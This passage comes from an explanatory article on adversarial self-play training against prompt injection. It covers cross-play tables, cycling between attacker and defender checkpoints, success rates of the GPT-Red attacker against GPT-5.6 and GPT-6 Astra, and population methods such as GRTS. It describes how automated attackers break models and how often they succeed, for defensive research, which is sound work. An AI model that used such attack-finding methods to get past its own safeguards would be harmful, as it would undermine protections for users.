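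| Improving game | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | **25** | 25 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Attacker 2 | 75 | **75** | 25 | 25 | 4 |
| Attacker 3 | 75 | 75 | **25** | 25 | 4 |
| Attacker 4 | 96 | 96 | 75 | **75** | 25 |
| Attacker 5 | 96 | 96 | 75 | 75 | **25** |

Both games produce the same training curve (25, 75, 25, 75, 25) but look quite different away from the diagonal. In the improving game, attack success never falls as you move down a column or rises as you move along a row, so later attackers do at least as well against every defender, and later defenders resist every attacker at least as well. In the cycling game, attacker 1 fails against its contemporary defender but succeeds three times in four against defenders 3 and 4, so an old weakness has reopened.

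The table also gives a lower bound on exploitability. For the final pair, this bound is the highest success rate of any saved attacker against defender 5 minus the lowest success rate of attacker 5 against any saved defender. In the cycling game the bound is 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points, while the true exploitability on this scale is 71. In the improving game it is 25 − 25 = 0, although the players have not converged. If the attacker's skill next rises to 6, it will succeed against defender 5 in 75% of attempts. A cross-play table can reveal a cycle, but it cannot prove that the players have reached an equilibrium because it contains only players that training has already produced.

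Checkpoints must also be close enough together to reveal cycling. If the trainer had kept only the first and fifth pairs, which are a full cycle apart, every entry in the cycling table would be 25 and training would appear to have settled.

### What GPT-Red's table shows

Wallace and colleagues made such a comparison on one instruction-following task in their controlled experiments. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking each saved defender, as in the columns of the improving game. This is good evidence against a simple cycle in which attackers lose earlier skills, at least at the spacing of those checkpoints.

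This result is not evidence of convergence, because the attackers were still gaining. It is also more informative about the attackers than about the defenders. A developer needs to look at the rows to know whether a later defender still resists the attacks that earlier defenders learned to resist.

The steady rise on held-out tests suggests that defenders did not forget much, but an average can hide a weakness that has returned. Results across OpenAI's releases also suggest little forgetting, though the models differ in much more than their adversarial training. On one fixed set of injections in search results and function calls, the failure rates implied by the GPT-5.6 system card fell from 57.7% for GPT-5.1 to 43.2% for GPT-5.2, 30.3% for GPT-5.4 and 9.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Replaying old attacks is the most direct check for forgetting, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra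 System Card* (2026) describes doing this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on. GPT-5.6, the shipped defender, therefore learned from an attacker with fixed weights and is not the last iterate of the self-play game.

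A convergence proof for the self-play stage would not automatically cover such a defender. In the comply-or-refuse game, every defender, including one that always complies, is a best response to an attacker at equilibrium. If the attacker is slightly off equilibrium, at a = 0.01, always complying becomes the only best response, and a new attacker can beat it every time. GPT-5.6 is less vulnerable than this example suggests if it can recognise injected instructions, since it can then resist many different attacks at once. That ability has to come from the variety of GPT-Red's attacks and from how well the model generalises.

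The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attack success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol; average over all attempts in held-out environments |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | Below 4% | Average over attempts; scenarios from a 2025 competition; no system-level safeguards |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | 11% to just under 50% | Includes the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half |
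| One class of direct attack found by a trained attacker | 4.1%, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 | Production settings with high reasoning effort |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | 0% | Fixed attacks; human inspection showed that the one recorded success was a grading error |

The lowest rates are easy to misread because they are averages per attempt. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of queries to the defender. At a rate of 0.05%, a thousand independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success, although real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much harder than others.

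In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach in training GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Robustness to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the failure rate by a factor of about 18. The starting figure fits the GPT-5.6 result above. Gray Swan, an outside security company, tested both generations on 1,810 selected attacks from its own competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards, a factor of about 3.

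Counting 15 attempts instead of one does not obviously explain the difference. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the Gray Swan figures would imply that the success rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. The defenders probably improved more against the kind of attacker they trained with than against others. They improved against both, which would be unlikely if training had only moved them around a cycle.

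### Keeping every policy

A developer who expects cycling can keep earlier iterates instead of relying on the last one. The Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS), from *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, did this in 2023. It treats a multi-turn conversation as a game in which each move is a sentence that a model generates token by token. GRTS repeatedly solves for the best mixture of its stored attackers and defenders, then adds new policies to the store. It also uses a diversity measure to discourage attackers from all using the same strategy.

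GRTS relies partly on fictitious play, a classical method in which each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, the averages approach equilibrium, but the latest strategies can be very poor. In the comply-or-refuse game, the defender's best response to any uneven average is to comply with everything or refuse everything, so the newest defender would lose every time to the right attacker.

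The two cross-play tables show when storing policies helps. In the cycling game, an even mix of defenders 2 and 3 limits every possible attacker to a 50% success rate, whereas the best attacker would beat defender 5 alone 85% of the time. In the improving game, defender 5 has the lowest attack success rate in every row, so mixing in any older defender weakens the defense.

Real games may combine the two patterns. In the GRTS experiments, red-teaming fit the "spinning top" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, strategies differ in overall skill but also beat one another in cycles, with the most cycling at intermediate skill levels. A population then helps get past the cycles, but the strongest policies depend on it less. This might also help explain the near-uniform progress of GPT-Red's attackers, which started from much more capable models, but nobody has tested that explanation.

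The guarantee requires each new policy in fictitious play to be at least close to a best response, which reinforcement learning on a language model may not find. If training misses an effective attack, the mixture can be an equilibrium among the stored policies and still be easy to exploit.

Storage is easier to manage. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so ten separate defenders need 280. Ten adapters of the size that La Malfa and colleagues used on their 14B model would together add only about 2.5 gigabytes to a single shared base. Filling in the cross-play table for ten attackers and ten defenders takes 40,000 conversations at 400 per pair, which gives each entry a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Adding one more attacker and one more defender adds 21 pairs.

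Deployment is harder because the operator has to keep every defender available and test each one after every change to the product, and users would get noticeably different behaviour from one conversation to the next. Drawing a defender at random also gives little protection against people who can retry. Suppose nine of ten equally likely defenders always resist an attack and the tenth fails 75% of the time. The attack works on 7.5% of first attempts, but an attacker who starts 20 conversations has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

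Training one network to imitate the mixture would remove most of these costs, but an attacker would look for prompts where the copy differs from the mixture. OpenAI avoids these costs by shipping one defender, which has no equilibrium guarantee.

### Whether convergence is the right aim

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The title of its post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025), describes an open-ended effort. If OpenAI is right, continuing change in self-play could be read in two ways.

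On the less favourable reading, the players have failed to converge, and the quality of the shipped defender depends on when training stops. This can be a problem even when both players are improving. In the second table, the newest attacker succeeds 75% of the time against defender 4 and 25% against defender 5, so a developer who stopped one checkpoint early would ship a much weaker model.

The other reading is that change is useful because the attacker keeps finding failures that the defender needs to learn about. Wallace and colleagues favour this view. They report that scaling up self-play uncovered new threats to existing models, and that further training reduced those threats. They expect stronger defenders to produce stronger attackers.

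This second reading covers two situations. In the first, an attacker discovers an attack that was always possible, so the game is the same and the earlier players were not at equilibrium. In the second, the game grows, for example when a developer lets an agent read images or connects it to email. Giving the attacker more options can lower the defender's equilibrium score but never raise it, so a defender that was at equilibrium before the change may become exploitable even though its weights are the same.

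When the game grows, the aim becomes to follow a moving equilibrium, and the convergence theory is still useful. Suppose the game is strongly monotone and its equilibrium moves by at most Δ between proximal steps. Each step divides the distance to the current equilibrium by at least 1 + ημ, and the movement then adds at most Δ. In the long run the distance is therefore at most

Δ(1 + ημ)/(ημ).

This bound is 2Δ if ημ = 1, and 11Δ if ημ = 0.1. In a game that is only monotone, a step is guaranteed not to increase the distance but may not reduce it, so there is no general bound of this kind and the errors may accumulate. There is no reason to expect a method that cycles in a fixed game to do better in a changing one.

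To help tell these readings apart, a developer could freeze the tasks, tools and permitted attacks, continue training both players, and replay old attacks against each new defender. If old attacks started working again, the players would be cycling. If only new attacks worked and they became steadily harder to find, the players would be making progress in a fixed game.

Even then, a decline in attack success might only mean that the attacker had stopped learning. At a success rate of 0.05%, an attacker succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning little to work with. GPT-Red is partly protected against this because it also trains against weaker defenders. It also often receives the defender's probability for each token, which can show whether a failed attack came close. Training a fresh opponent against the frozen model, as was done for magnetic mirror descent, is a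 stronger check.
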